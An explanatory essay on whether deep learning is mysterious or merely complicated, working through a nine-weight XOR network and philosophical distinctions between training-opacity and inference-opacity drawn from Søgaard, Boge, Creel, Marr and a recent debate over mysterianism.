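# Whether deep learning is mysterious or only complicated, and why experts worry about explaining its outputs

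## What can be seen inside a trained network, and what that leaves unexplained

Deep learning is a method of making computer programs from examples. Programmers write a general structure, called an artificial neural network, that contains many adjustable numbers. They also write a training procedure that changes those numbers step by step until the network's outputs on example data come close to the right ones. Chatbots, image generators and speech recognisers are all made this way. The people who build such a network can read every number in it and repeat every step of its arithmetic, but often they cannot say why it gave one answer rather than another. In the talk *AI3SD Video*, the philosopher William McNeill (2022) presented this as a puzzle, because leading designers call these networks opaque or inexplicable even though we know everything that goes on within them, and usually the data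 and design decisions behind them too.

A network small enough to work by hand shows how both halves of the puzzle can be true.

### A network with nine numbers

The building block of a network is the unit. A unit multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and puts the sum through a simple fixed function (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024, *Speech and Language Processing*). A very common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Training adjusts the weights and biases, and people often call both "weights".

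Take two inputs, x1 and x2, each either 0 (off) or 1 (on). The output should be 1 when exactly one input is on, and 0 otherwise. This looks trivial, but Minsky and Papert proved in 1969 that a single unit of the early kind, the perceptron, cannot do it. Two layers of units can. Jurafsky and Martin print a set of weights that works, which they take from a 2016 textbook by Goodfellow and colleagues:

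h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 − 2·h2

The units h1 and h2 are called "hidden" only because they stand between the input and the output y. (Jurafsky and Martin also apply a ReLU to the output, which doesn't change the result for these inputs.) The network has nine adjustable numbers: four weights from the inputs to the hidden units, all equal to 1; two hidden biases, 0 and −1; two weights into the output, 1 and −2; and an output bias of 0.

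One run from input to output, with the weights held fixed, is a forward pass. For the input (1,0) the sum x1 + x2 is 1. So h1 = ReLU(1) = 1, h2 = ReLU(0) = 0, and y = 1 − 2·0 = 1, which is right. For (1,1) the sum is 2. Now h1 = 2, h2 = ReLU(1) = 1, and y = 2 − 2·1 = 0, also right. The other two inputs come out correctly as well:

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
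| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

### How training sets the numbers

Somebody chose these nine numbers by hand. In practice they come from training, and one step of it fits on a few lines.

Suppose the last weight is −1.5 instead of −2, and the input is (1,1). The hidden units still give 2 and 1, so y = 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, where the target is 0. A loss function expresses the error as a single number to reduce, here half the squared error, ½(y − target)², which is 0.125. The gradient is the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. For the last weight the slope is (y − target)·h2 = 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Because it is positive, a slightly larger weight would increase the loss, so the weight should go down. Çöltekin (2026), in *Gradient descent*, gives the rule as w ← w − η∇J(w), where J is the loss, ∇J its gradient and η the learning rate, which sets the size of the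 step. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new weight is −1.5 − 0.1 × 0.5 = −1.55. The output for (1,1) falls to 0.45 and the loss to about 0.101. Each further step on the same example removes a tenth of the remaining error, and the weight moves towards −2.

The best weight for a very simple model can be calculated directly. Çöltekin works through an example with one weight and two data points, whose loss is 20w² − 16w + 5. School calculus puts the lowest point at w = 2/5. Many machine-learning problems have no formula for the lowest point, so algorithms search for it in small steps instead.

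Real training also changes all the numbers at once. For weights further back in the network, an algorithm called backpropagation calculates each weight's slope by multiplying the slopes along the path from that weight to the loss. The weight from x1 to h2, for instance, has a slope of 0.5 × (−1.5) × 1 = −0.75, so one step raises it from 1 to 1.075. If all nine numbers are adjusted on this one example, the output for (1,1) falls from 0.5 to about −0.28. The output for (1,0), which was correct, falls from 1 to about 0.53, and later steps on other examples have to correct that. A training run is a very long series of such adjustments, and nobody writes down what a given unit is for at any point.

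### The trace and the explanation

One way to explain why the original network gives 0 for (1,1) is to give a trace, a complete record of the numbers in one forward pass. The sum is 2, h1 is 2, h2 is 1, and 2 − 2·1 is 0. Another is to say that h1 counts the inputs that are on, and h2 is above zero only when both are on, in which case the output subtracts 2 and cancels the count.

Both replies are true, but only the second is an explanation in the usual sense. The trace covers a single input and has to be redone for the next. The explanation covers all four inputs in one sentence and also lets us predict the effects of changing the network. Removing h2 would make the output equal the count, so (1,1) would give 2. Changing the last weight to −1.5 would make the cancelling fall short by a half, which is the error that the training step began to correct.

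The explanation has a limit that the trace does not. When both inputs are 0.5, the network outputs 1, although neither input is fully on. The one-sentence explanation assumes inputs of 0 or 1, whereas the arithmetic in the trace is correct for any numbers. The explanation is shorter because it relies on a condition like this, and with a larger network it may be hard to know where the condition stops holding.

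In *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience*, Gao and Ganguli (2015) borrow a test of understanding from the physicist Richard Feynman, who held that we understand a physical theory if we can say something about the solutions of its equations without solving them. Similarly, anyone who knows what h1 and h2 do can give the output for (1,1) without multiplying anything. Gao and Ganguli apply the same standard to brains. If they could predict behaviour only by simulating a circuit in full detail, they would be reluctant to say they understood how the behaviour arises.

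A computation can be too long to read and still be explainable, as the proof of the four-colour theorem suggests. In 1977 Appel and Haken proved that any map needs at most four colours if neighbouring regions are to differ, by having a computer check 1,834 cases over more than a month of continuous running. No mathematician can check that computation line by line. But Duede and Davey (2024) point out in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* that Appel and Haken knew exactly what their program was doing. At any moment they could in principle say which case it had reached and how far the check had got, since it followed the method they would have used themselves. Duede and Davey then imagine a neural network trained to sort the same cases. Its users might be able to say which case it was processing, but in general they could not say how it was evaluating that case. Both computations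 are too long to follow by eye, but the older program has a short explanation because Appel and Haken wrote it to carry out a method they could already describe.

### The same parts by the billion

A large language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, has the same basic parts in a more elaborate arrangement. Its output is a list of probabilities, one for each word or fragment of a word that might come next. Training uses gradient descent to reduce a loss, and Jurafsky and Martin give the usual loss for this task as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the word that came next. A probability of 0.74 for the right word gives a loss of about 0.30, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6.

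Every step of the calculation can still be traced in a large network. In a network built like the small one, each connection weight is used in one multiplication per forward pass, so ten billion weights mean about ten billion multiplications. At one a second, a person would need more than three centuries to produce a single word, but a computer does them in a moment and can store any intermediate number a researcher asks for. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts this with the study of brains, since researchers can measure, replicate and manipulate a language model's internal operations precisely and comprehensively but cannot do the same with living tissue.

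Lillicrap and Kording (2019) note in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. After training, the network's knowledge is in millions of weights, all of which they can inspect. Yet they write that they cannot say how the network tells a cat from a dog, beyond pointing to those weights and the elementary operations.

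In *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, Gyges gives the example of a chatbot that was asked for a poem about bees in trochaic hexameter and produced one. Gyges can explain much of why it did so, since somebody asked for the poem and the training data contained poems, text about bees, and poems about bees. But each word of the poem depended on every word of the request, the words already written, a small random factor, and the network's millions or billions of numbers. Gyges does not know which of those numbers mattered, or by what steps they produced a line that scans.

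The companies that make the models report the same thing. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, writes that anyone who looks inside a model finds "vast matrices of billions of numbers", and that nobody can say precisely why it chooses certain words over others. There has been real progress since Lillicrap and Kording wrote. The essay describes short explanations found for a small number of mechanisms inside Anthropic's own models, but Amodei estimates that a model probably contains millions of such mechanisms.

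The gap exists because machine learning developers write the training procedure, and that procedure produces the solution. A conventional programmer works out the solution first and then turns it into code. According to *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019), developers in machine learning have limited influence on how the system solves its problem, which is partly why the method finds solutions that people would have missed. Duede and Davey call the training code transparent, and mention that students in a first course often have to program backpropagation themselves. They call the trained model transparent only in a "numerically trivial" sense, because the weights can be inspected but no one can take them in.

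### No access, or no comprehension

People use the phrase "black box" for two different complaints. One is a lack of access, as when someone uses a chatbot through a website and cannot see its weights. The owner could fix that by publishing them. The other is a lack of comprehension, which remains when a developer has the weights but still cannot say why the model mentioned clover in a poem. Publishing more would not help with that.

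Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, draws nearly the same distinction. She defines a black box as a function that is either too complicated for any human to comprehend or proprietary, and she generally places deep-learning models in the first group. Her main example of the second is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again, and whose formula its owner keeps private. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), summarising Rudin, adds that the documentation for COMPAS suggests a model that people could comprehend if they were allowed to see it. The nine-number network would be in the same position if its owner kept it secret, since customers could not see how it worked but the owner would understand it easily. A large language model that anyone may download is the reverse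 case, because its weights are available to everyone but nobody can explain how they produce its outputs.

Burrell's 2016 article *How the machine thinks* describes a further obstacle, technical illiteracy, which affects people who could obtain a system's code but couldn't read it. A course in programming and calculus removes that obstacle, but even experts face the opacity that Burrell traces to the nature and scale of machine learning.

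Some writers would stop using "black box" to describe the developer's situation. James Henry, an amateur researcher, argues in *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain* (2026) that the phrase suggests nobody can look inside, when anyone with the weights can read a model's internal state layer by layer. He draws a comparison with the roundworm *C. elegans*. Biologists have had the wiring diagram of its 302 neurons since the 1980s, and they still argue about what the worm does and why. The comparison is fair up to a point, but it also shows that researchers can have a complete diagram for decades without reaching an explanation.

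Whether the missing explanation is a mystery in principle or only a large, tangled piece of unfinished work may depend on what exactly is missing. It could be a theory of why training works at all, a history of how one particular model came out of its data, or an account of which internal factors produced one particular output. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) holds that both the learning process and its product remain relatively incomprehensible, although experts are often said to worry about the outputs alone. The leading AI companies have their models' weights but don't understand what the models are doing. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), every one of these companies now has a team trying to work that out for its own AI.

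## Two kinds of opacity, in how a model was formed and in why it gives an output

People who ask for an explanation of a deep-learning system may want an answer to any of three questions:

- Why does training work at all? Gradient descent only reduces the error on the examples it uses, yet the resulting networks often generalise, meaning that they also do well on data that played no part in training. An answer would be a theory of training, and it would cover many networks at once.
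- How did this model's weights come from its data? This concerns the history of one network. If the nine-number network had come from a training run, an answer would say which examples pushed its last weight towards −2, and in what order.
- Why did this model give this output for this input? Here the network is finished and its weights stay fixed. An answer would pick out the internal factors that mattered, such as the way h2 cancels the count for the input (1,1).

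Answering one of these questions can leave the others open. The explanation of the output for (1,1) doesn't depend on knowing that somebody chose the −2 by hand. A mathematician might prove that networks of a certain shape, given enough examples, will get at least 99 in 100 new cases right, and still not know which units one of them uses to recognise a cat. A company that logged every example and every update in a training run could replay the run and get the same weights, but it would be no better at interpreting them.

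### Definitions and a test

Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, names two of these gaps. A network is inference-opaque when human experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives an output y for an input x. It is training-opaque when they cannot say how, in general, its parameters came from its training data.

In these definitions, experts inspect the model, so neither secrecy nor a lack of technical training counts as opacity. The phrase "in general" means that a model is still opaque if an expert can explain a hundred of its outputs but not the next thousand. Inference-opacity is therefore slightly broader than the question of why a model gave one particular output.

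Søgaard illustrates the difference with a doctor who has to justify a cancer diagnosis. She may point to evidence in the current case, such as a patch on the scan that looks like a tumour, or to cases she learned from, such as earlier cancer patients with matching symptoms. Researchers try to trace a network's outputs back to particular training examples, but Søgaard calls the results generally unreliable.

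He then asks where each kind of opacity comes from. Other writers have blamed five properties of deep networks. The networks are large. They are continuous, because they pass along numbers that can take any value, and nonlinear, so doubling an input need not double the output. They are also instrumental, which here means that nobody assigns a meaning to the numbers inside them. Finally, their training is incremental, because it adjusts the weights using one small random batch of examples at a time.

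To test whether a property makes models opaque, Søgaard adds it to a model that everybody finds transparent and checks whether the model becomes opaque. If it does, the property is sufficient for opacity. The reverse test, removing the property from a network to see whether the network becomes clear, fails if opacity has several causes, just as shortening a book's long sentences won't make it easy if its subject is also hard.

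One of his starting models is a small decision tree, a flowchart of if-else rules that an algorithm learns from data. His example gives red cylinders and blue boxes a 1, and red boxes and blue cylinders a 0. If x1 means "blue" and x2 means "cylinder", the tree gives the same output as the nine-number network in all four cases.

The other is a small Naive Bayes classifier, which learns how often each feature turns up in each class and multiplies the resulting probabilities. Suppose classes 1 and 0 are equally common, and that 90% of the things in class 1 are boxes and the rest are cylinders, while class 0 is half boxes and half cylinders. For a box, class 1 scores 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and class 0 scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the classifier chooses class 1. For a cylinder, the scores are 0.05 and 0.25, so it chooses class 0. Anyone can follow the reasoning, and anyone with the data can check the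 90% by counting.

Søgaard's verdicts on the five properties are these:

| Property | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Yes | No |
| Continuity | No | No |
| Nonlinearity | No | No |
| Instrumentality | No | No |
| Incrementality | No | Yes, unless the result is sure to be the same in any order |

Continuity does not explain why deep learning is opaque. Small Naive Bayes models use probabilities, which are continuous, and people still find them easy to understand.

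A nonlinear model can still be clear, although many writers blame nonlinearity for opacity. The decision tree for coloured shapes is nonlinear and easy to follow. A ReLU is no harder to understand than a tax that starts above a threshold. Søgaard also chains two such threshold rules. If x is above 30, then f = 3x + 4, and otherwise f = x. If f is above 15, then g = 4f + 3, and otherwise g = x. With a little patience, a reader can work out that g equals x up to 15, then 4x + 3 up to 30, and 12x + 19 beyond that. Inputs of 10, 20 and 40 give 10, 83 and 499. A longer chain would be harder to follow, but Søgaard attributes that to its size rather than its nonlinearity.

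He uses a similar example against Zerilli, another philosopher, who made linearity the dividing line. In Zerilli's terms, a large linear model may not be "fathomable", because nobody can take it in all at once, but it is still "intelligible", because people can inspect it. Søgaard adds a rule to the small Naive Bayes classifier so that it outputs "confident" if the probability of class 1 is above 0.8 or below 0.2, and "not confident" otherwise. With the figures above, that probability is about 0.64 for a box and 0.17 for a cylinder, so the output is "confident" only for a cylinder. The rule is nonlinear, so it would be unintelligible by Zerilli's criterion, yet nobody would struggle to understand it.

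As for instrumentality, some critics say hidden units are opaque because they have no inherent meaning. Søgaard replies that scientists combine variables all the time. Mass is volume times density, and a decision tree with a rule about mass is no harder to read than one with a rule about volume. The unit h2 in the nine-number network has no inherent meaning, but its role is easy to see.

### A large model with a plain history, and a small one without

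That leaves size and incremental training. Søgaard's cases for these two also show that inference-opacity and training-opacity can come apart in both directions.

Søgaard concludes that a Naive Bayes model with a million parameters is inference-opaque, meaning that an expert could not explain its outputs. He expects many machine-learning researchers to say, without much thought, that an expert could. The model treats its features as independent, so an expert could go through the parameters one by one and pick out those that made the difference. This works when only a few parameters mattered, but there are often more. In a classifier that separates positive film reviews from negative ones, a positive review of 50 words might contain 4 positive words and 2 negative ones, and a review of 100 words might contain 8 and 4. "These eight words outweigh these four" is already a crude explanation,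 and as reviews get longer, the words that matter soon exceed what anyone can hold in short-term memory.

The way the model was formed is still simple. Each parameter reflects a frequency, such as the share of positive reviews that contain the word "superb", and anyone with the reviews can compute it, regardless of their order. Even if the model has a million parameters, an expert can explain where any one of them came from, so the model is not training-opaque.

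The verdict on its outputs is open to doubt. An expert could say that a very long review contains 800 positive words and 400 negative ones of similar weight. This statement is short and true, and it supports the prediction that removing 500 of the positive words should reverse the result. Whether it explains the output depends on how much detail the person asking wants. Such a tally may not be possible for a deep network, because the effect of one word can depend on all the others. Søgaard grants that these interdependencies make deep networks more complex. But if they also determine whether a short explanation exists, two models of the same size can differ in how opaque they are.

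A network with only two parameters is the reverse case. An expert can see what it does with them, but Søgaard counts it as training-opaque because the parameters' values depend on the order in which the examples arrived.

A model with one weight shows how this happens. Its output is the weight w, which starts at 0, and it is trained on half squared error with a learning rate of 0.5. It gets two conflicting examples, one with a target of 1 and one with a target of 0. If the 1 comes first, w rises to 0.5 and then falls to 0.25. If the 0 comes first, w stays at 0 and then rises to 0.5. A method that averaged the two targets would get 0.5 in either order. In a real training run, thousands or millions of examples affect each parameter, some of them several times, and Søgaard assumes that nobody keeps a record of their order after training.

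Incremental training does not always have this effect. ID5R, an algorithm that builds a decision tree from examples as they arrive, is guaranteed to produce the same tree whatever their order. Training-opacity therefore comes from sensitivity to the order of the examples.

The two-parameter network is opaque partly because people lack access to details of its training, which a developer could fix by saving the starting values and the order of the examples. Even then, the training history would be a very long list of small updates. An expert could check any one of them and still have no short explanation of why the two parameters ended up with their final values. So size matters for training-opacity too, but measured by the length of the training history rather than the number of weights.

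### Two identical networks

Søgaard also has a general argument that training history is irrelevant to inference-opacity. Networks usually start from random weights. Suppose that network A reaches its final weights after training on many examples, while network B starts with exactly the same weights by chance, without any training. Since A and B are identical, they must be equally inference-opaque, so inference-opacity cannot depend on how a network got its weights.

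Such a coincidence is possible but extremely unlikely. If a computer stored each of the small network's nine numbers in 16 bits, and every pattern of bits were equally likely, the chance of drawing one particular set would be 1 in 2^144, or about 1 in 2 × 10^43. But the argument does not depend on drawing the numbers by chance, because a person can type them in, and a training run could in principle arrive at the same ones. Both networks would then do the same arithmetic for every input, so "h2 cancels the count" would be true of both or of neither.

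The argument is sound for explanations that refer only to weights and internal activity, but it does not address three other roles for history.

A model's history can be useful evidence of how it works. A researcher who knows that A learned from photographs of animals has a reason to look for units that respond to ears or fur. Someone who found B without knowing its history would have no such starting point, although B performs the same computation. Søgaard's definition excludes this difference because it concerns only what experts can say when they inspect the model.

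How a model was trained also affects some answers to why it gives an output. Suppose models A and B follow the same steps to flag the same patch on a scan, and are right equally often. A flags the patch because patients with similar patches in its training data had cancer, which explains its accuracy. No patient data influenced B's weights, so its accuracy is a fluke. A hospital deciding whether to trust a model's output on a new kind of scanner would want to know about the training data as well as the steps.

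Finally, Søgaard's argument concerns networks with the same weights. Different ways of training normally lead to different weights, and some of the resulting networks may be easier to read than others. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* holds that a better understanding of the learning process would most likely help explain predictions too, since the learned function is a direct product of that process. This is compatible with Søgaard's argument. Once the weights are known, their history adds nothing to an account of the forward pass, but researchers could use a theory of how training shapes weights to decide what to look for in them.

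### Whether the properties matter only together

Søgaard's test adds properties one at a time, so a critic may object that deep networks are opaque because they have all five at once. He replies that many deep networks lack some of the five, since some do without nonlinear functions and others use binary weights. All the relevant ones are large, instrumental and incremental, but so are other methods. His examples include online random forests, which combine many decision trees and update them as data come in. People usually consider these forests inference-transparent. He also replies that he has found no small inference-opaque model in the literature, and he offers the "bold empirical hypothesis" that there are none. He admits that he has no proof that size is the only sufficient source.

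Random forests do not settle whether size alone makes a model inference-opaque. If a large forest is transparent, size is not enough. If it is opaque, it supports the critic as much as it supports Søgaard, because it combines size with instrumentality and incremental training. A small forest clearly shows that instrumentality and incremental training do not make a model inference-opaque without size.

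A simple calculation suggests that at least one combination does matter, that of many weights with ReLUs. A network with two inputs, 1,000 hidden units and one output has 4,001 weights and biases. Without ReLUs, each unit would only multiply and add, so the output would reduce to y = a·x1 + b·x2 + c, whatever the weights and biases were. An expert could work out a, b and c and explain any output from them alone.

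With the ReLUs back in the hidden units, each unit divides the plane of possible inputs along a line and outputs zero on one side. A thousand lines can cut the plane into as many as 500,501 regions, each with its own formula for y. Both networks have 4,001 adjustable numbers, but only the one without ReLUs can always be reduced to three.

So size is not quite sufficient for inference-opacity, because a large model may reduce to a small one, though nonlinearity, among other things, can prevent this. The evidence better supports the idea that size is necessary, which is what Søgaard's hypothesis about small models amounts to. He comes close to the first point himself when he accepts in a footnote that some architectures may need a million parameters to express what others express in a thousand. He also cites work in which researchers train compact models to imitate large ones. The number of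 weights is therefore only a rough guide to how much an expert would have to take in.

### Other ways of dividing opacity

Several philosophers and computer scientists had already drawn similar distinctions, which *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* calls "related, but inequivalent". The distinctions differ mainly in which of the three questions they cover.

In 2022, the philosopher Florian Boge drew the distinction closest to Søgaard's, between how-opacity and what-opacity. How-opacity concerns how a network changes its function in response to data, and what-opacity concerns what it has learned. How-opacity is roughly Søgaard's training-opacity, with less emphasis on tracing particular weights to particular data. According to Søgaard, Boge considers what-opacity unique to deep networks, whereas researchers also find inference-opacity in other kinds of model, so the two cannot be quite the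 same.

Suppose physicists remove all information about mass from the data they give to a network, and it can no longer pick out the particle collisions they are interested in. They can infer that the network had relied on mass, which tells them something about what it had learned. But they still do not know which units used that information, or why the network picked out one collision rather than another. What-opacity concerns the patterns in the world that a network has learned to exploit, and someone could reduce it a good deal without being able to explain a single output. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* defines its own term "prediction opacity" in much the same way, as not knowing which real-world patterns the learned function encodes.

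Neither Søgaard's two kinds of opacity nor Boge's separately cover why training works in general. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton's concept of "algorithmic transparency" comes closer. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* reports his view that neural networks lack this transparency because researchers do not understand the heuristic procedures that optimise them. This problem concerns the training method, so it would remain even if someone had a complete history of one model or could explain all its outputs. The article's own term, "learning opacity", also covers the dynamics of training, such as how fast it converges.

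*The Opacity of Descent* also concentrates on the method. It says that researchers can base the design of networks and loss functions on ideas they can put into words, but cannot foresee the character of what optimisation produces and understand it only afterwards. This is part of the question about training in general, since a good theory would also let researchers predict what sort of network to expect. It does not bear directly on whether experts can explain an output once they have the network.

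Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, starts from scientific computing as a whole and distinguishes three forms of transparency. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a program carries out. Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowing what happened in a particular run of the program, including the hardware and data used. Like Søgaard, she sets aside opacity caused by secrecy or lack of training and considers only opacity that affects even skilled people.

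Her scheme also covers programs that do not learn. A climate model, for instance, can be functionally opaque even though people wrote every line of it. Such models are built up piece by piece, and programmers join the parts with "kludges", local fixes that make the model work but have no basis in theory. The model may appear to follow a tidy algorithm while the kludges change what it does.

Creel notes that a machine-learning system contains at least two algorithms, the one that guides the learning and the one that results from it, and she means functional transparency to cover both. Søgaard therefore places two categories, training-opacity and inference-opacity, under this heading. For the learning algorithm, Creel's standard is easy to meet, because developers know that they are using gradient descent and can write down its rule. But they may still not know why it produces networks that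 generalise. Functional transparency requires knowing which algorithm a program follows but not why it succeeds, so a system can be functionally transparent while the general question about training remains open.

The structural and run levels, which Søgaard leaves out, matter for the other two questions. Suppose a fault in a hospital's software turns a scan upside down before it reaches the network, and the network then misses a tumour. Someone who understood the weights perfectly would still not know what went wrong, because the cause is in that particular run. Training is also a run of a program, and the order of the training examples is a fact about that run. If nobody recorded the order, that looks more like a lack of run transparency than of functional transparency, although Søgaard counts training-opacity as functional.

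Creel's three forms of transparency draw on concepts from classical computing that David Marr, who studied vision, had used to develop three levels for describing information-processing systems. The top level is what a system computes and why, the middle one is the representations and steps it uses, and the lowest is the hardware. Creel's functional and run transparency resemble Marr's middle and lowest levels. Marr's levels do not separate training in general from the history of one model, but they help to locate the gap in explanations of outputs. A chatbot's developers know what it computes and can trace every multiplication, so they mainly lack an account of the middle level. *Clarifying the Opacity of Neural Networks* (Raleigh and Knoks, 2025) cites Marr along with Søgaard, Boge and Creel, and also refers to recent studies of small algorithms inside language models.

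## Whether knowing the mathematics is already understanding

Some researchers think that the people who designed the units, chose the task and wrote the training code already understand the trained network, and that calling it mysterious is either a mistake or a sales pitch. Others look at the same code and weights and conclude that we still lack the most useful knowledge. The two sides disagree partly because "mysterious" can mean several things.

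### What "mysterious" can mean

In its strongest sense, "mysterious" means that no known law explains what a thing does. The Sun was mysterious in this way in the nineteenth century, when physicists knew of no process that could have kept it hot for long enough. Neural networks are not mysterious in this way, because people wrote the rules for every step of a forward pass. Anyone who applies those rules to the weights gets the network's output, apart from rounding. If some unknown influence were at work, the two results would differ. Chatbots often give different replies to the same question, but only because the program usually picks each word at random, using probabilities that the model has calculated, and a programmer can switch off this random choice.

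A thing can also obey ordinary laws and still be beyond human comprehension, as long division is beyond a dog. Philosophers who take this view of the human mind are known as mysterians. In *Mysterianism Revisited*, McGinn (2014) names himself and Noam Chomsky as the thinkers most associated with the view. He complains that the label makes them sound like mystics who believe in spooky forces. His own name for the view was "transcendental naturalism". He also describes weaker forms of it, distinguishing the claim that something is probably beyond us from the claim that, for all we know, it may be.

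Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science, proposed a similar idea for computer simulations. He called a process essentially opaque if beings with our capacities could not remove its opacity, however hard they tried. Whether a process fits this definition depends largely on what they are supposed to know about it. Nobody could follow ten billion multiplications one at a time, so the full trace of a large network is essentially opaque to an unaided person. The full trace of Appel and Haken's computer check of the four-colour theorem is opaque in the same way, yet the method behind the check can be described briefly. An explanation can leave out most of the trace, so it may be short enough for us to follow even when the trace is too long.

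Finally, people call something mysterious when nobody has yet found a usable account of it. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) uses the word this way when it discusses a criticism of networks as models of the brain. Because training sets the weights, the principles by which the networks work "remain mysterious", even when the networks predict the activity of real neurons. This describes the present state of research, which could change within ten years, and implies nothing about the limits of human minds.

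### The argument against mystery

Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, reject all such talk. They consider it "inappropriate at best and malicious at worst" to apply mysterianism to machines that people have engineered. Zakai, who works in computer science and neuroscience, replied in June 2026 and quoted several passages from their preprint. Put together, their argument runs roughly as follows:

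1. People designed and built neural networks, so they know the mechanism.
2. They also know what the networks are for, and the mathematical task, which is to map inputs to target outputs.
3. A single unit does essentially the same calculation as logistic regression, a standard statistical method that experts understand. Hundreds or thousands of units are more of the same.
4. Nobody can fully predict or control a network, but this is equally true of pendulums and databases, and experts understand those.
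5. So when people say that nobody understands neural networks, "understand" has no technical meaning. The word serves a story that sells AI by mystifying it.

The first premise is true of a network's layout and training objective, which engineers choose, but not of its weights. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) emphasizes the weights and concludes that networks "aren't built; they're grown", so researchers have to investigate them much as natural scientists investigate nature. A car designer can explain the brakes because she chose each part to do a job, but a chatbot's engineers can't explain its weights that way because nobody chose them to do particular jobs.

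The fourth premise is sound but limited. One of the preprint's examples is the double pendulum, in which one rod swings from the end of another. A tiny difference in the starting position soon leads to very different motion, so nobody can predict it for long, but physicists have its equations and understand it. Being unable to predict something therefore doesn't prove that we don't understand it.

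A trained network presents the opposite difficulty, because anyone with the weights can predict its output by running it and still have no explanation. Its equations also have to contain much more than those of an ideal double pendulum, which need only two masses, two lengths, the strength of gravity and a starting position. A large network's equations fit on a page only if we leave out the values of the weights, which are all that distinguishes a trained network from an untrained one.

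### Marr's levels and a chess engine

Zakai's main objection uses Marr's three levels of analysis: computational, algorithmic and implementation. The levels are partly independent, because different algorithms can serve the same purpose and different devices can run the same algorithm. Zakai accepts that experts know a network's purpose and its arithmetic, but says the preprint passes over the algorithmic level in between.

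He illustrates this with a traditional chess engine, a hand-written program that chooses moves. Its purpose is to win, and its implementation is code, perhaps in C++, running on a processor. Between the purpose and the implementation, there are many possible methods. The engine might look up the position in a stored list, or it might calculate a few moves ahead and score the positions it reaches, with 3 points for each knight and 5 for each rook. It might also do both.

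Suppose somebody has bet money on beating this engine. Knowing that it is built to win does not help much, and access to the computer helps only if they are allowed to interfere with it. It would help to know that the engine calculates no more than three moves ahead, because it will then miss a threat that takes four moves to carry out. If it only looks up stored positions, an even easier plan is to play odd moves until the game reaches a position that is not stored. Odd moves alone would achieve little against an engine that calculates. So the choice of plan depends on a fact about the algorithm, which knowledge of the other two levels does not directly supply. Even someone with the source code would still need to find the search depth in it.

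The programmers of a traditional engine can say which method they used, but people who train a chess network cannot, because they supply positions and correct answers without specifying whether the network should memorise or calculate, or how far ahead it should look. The examples do not determine the method either. If every game came from a player who calculates two moves ahead, the network might learn to do the same, or it might memorise the games. The difference would show only in positions that those games did not contain.

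Zakai stresses that none of this is metaphysical. Chess puzzles can reveal how far ahead a human player calculates, and similar tests could show the same for a network. Researchers have already found internal representations of the board in networks that play chess. He sees no reason to think the remaining questions are unsolvable.

He may even concede too much about the computational level. Guest and colleagues refer to the function that networks "are asked to approximate", but a network may actually compute a different one. The nine-number network's task doesn't specify an answer for half-on inputs, for example, but the network still gives one. Finding out what a large model does on unusual inputs is a research project in itself.

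### One unit and many

The argument depends most heavily on its third premise. Logistic regression estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. With two inputs its formula is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b.

This is a unit like those in the nine-number network, but with an S-shaped function instead of the ReLU. The probability is above one half exactly when z is above zero. In a passage that Zakai quotes, Guest and colleagues ask what difference it makes when there are "many hundreds or thousands" of such units.

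The nine-number network answers yes when exactly one input is on, and a little algebra shows why one unit can't do this. With both inputs off, z equals b, so b must be negative. With one input on, w1 + b and w2 + b must both be positive. Adding these two gives w1 + w2 + 2b > 0, so w1 + w2 + b is greater than −b, which is positive. But with both inputs on, w1 + w2 + b must be negative, so no set of weights can meet all four conditions.

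Even when people know exactly what each hidden unit does, they don't yet know what the network does. If the hidden units h1 and h2 stay as they were and only the two output weights change, the same parts produce three different rules:

| Weight from h1 | Weight from h2 | No input on | One on | Both on | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Exactly one |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | At least one |
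| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Both |

Zakai goes much further. Mathematicians have proved that a large enough network can approximate any reasonable function as closely as anyone likes. A network that feeds its output back into itself can in principle run any algorithm that a computer can.

These theorems are less decisive than they sound. A big enough lookup table can also reproduce any function with a finite list of inputs, and nobody finds lookup tables hard to understand. The theorems do establish that knowing how the units work doesn't tell us which algorithm a network runs. Zakai adds that a particular network may be too small for a given algorithm, and that nobody knows whether training can find every algorithm the network is large enough to run.

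A defender of the preprint could reply that the weights are also part of the known mechanism, so anyone who has them can work out which rule they produce. This takes a minute for the three small networks, but researchers are still trying to do it for networks with billions of weights. Fermat's equation, xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ, needs only school arithmetic to state, but mathematicians took more than three centuries to prove that it has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. The proof taught them something new, even though they already knew everything needed to state the problem.

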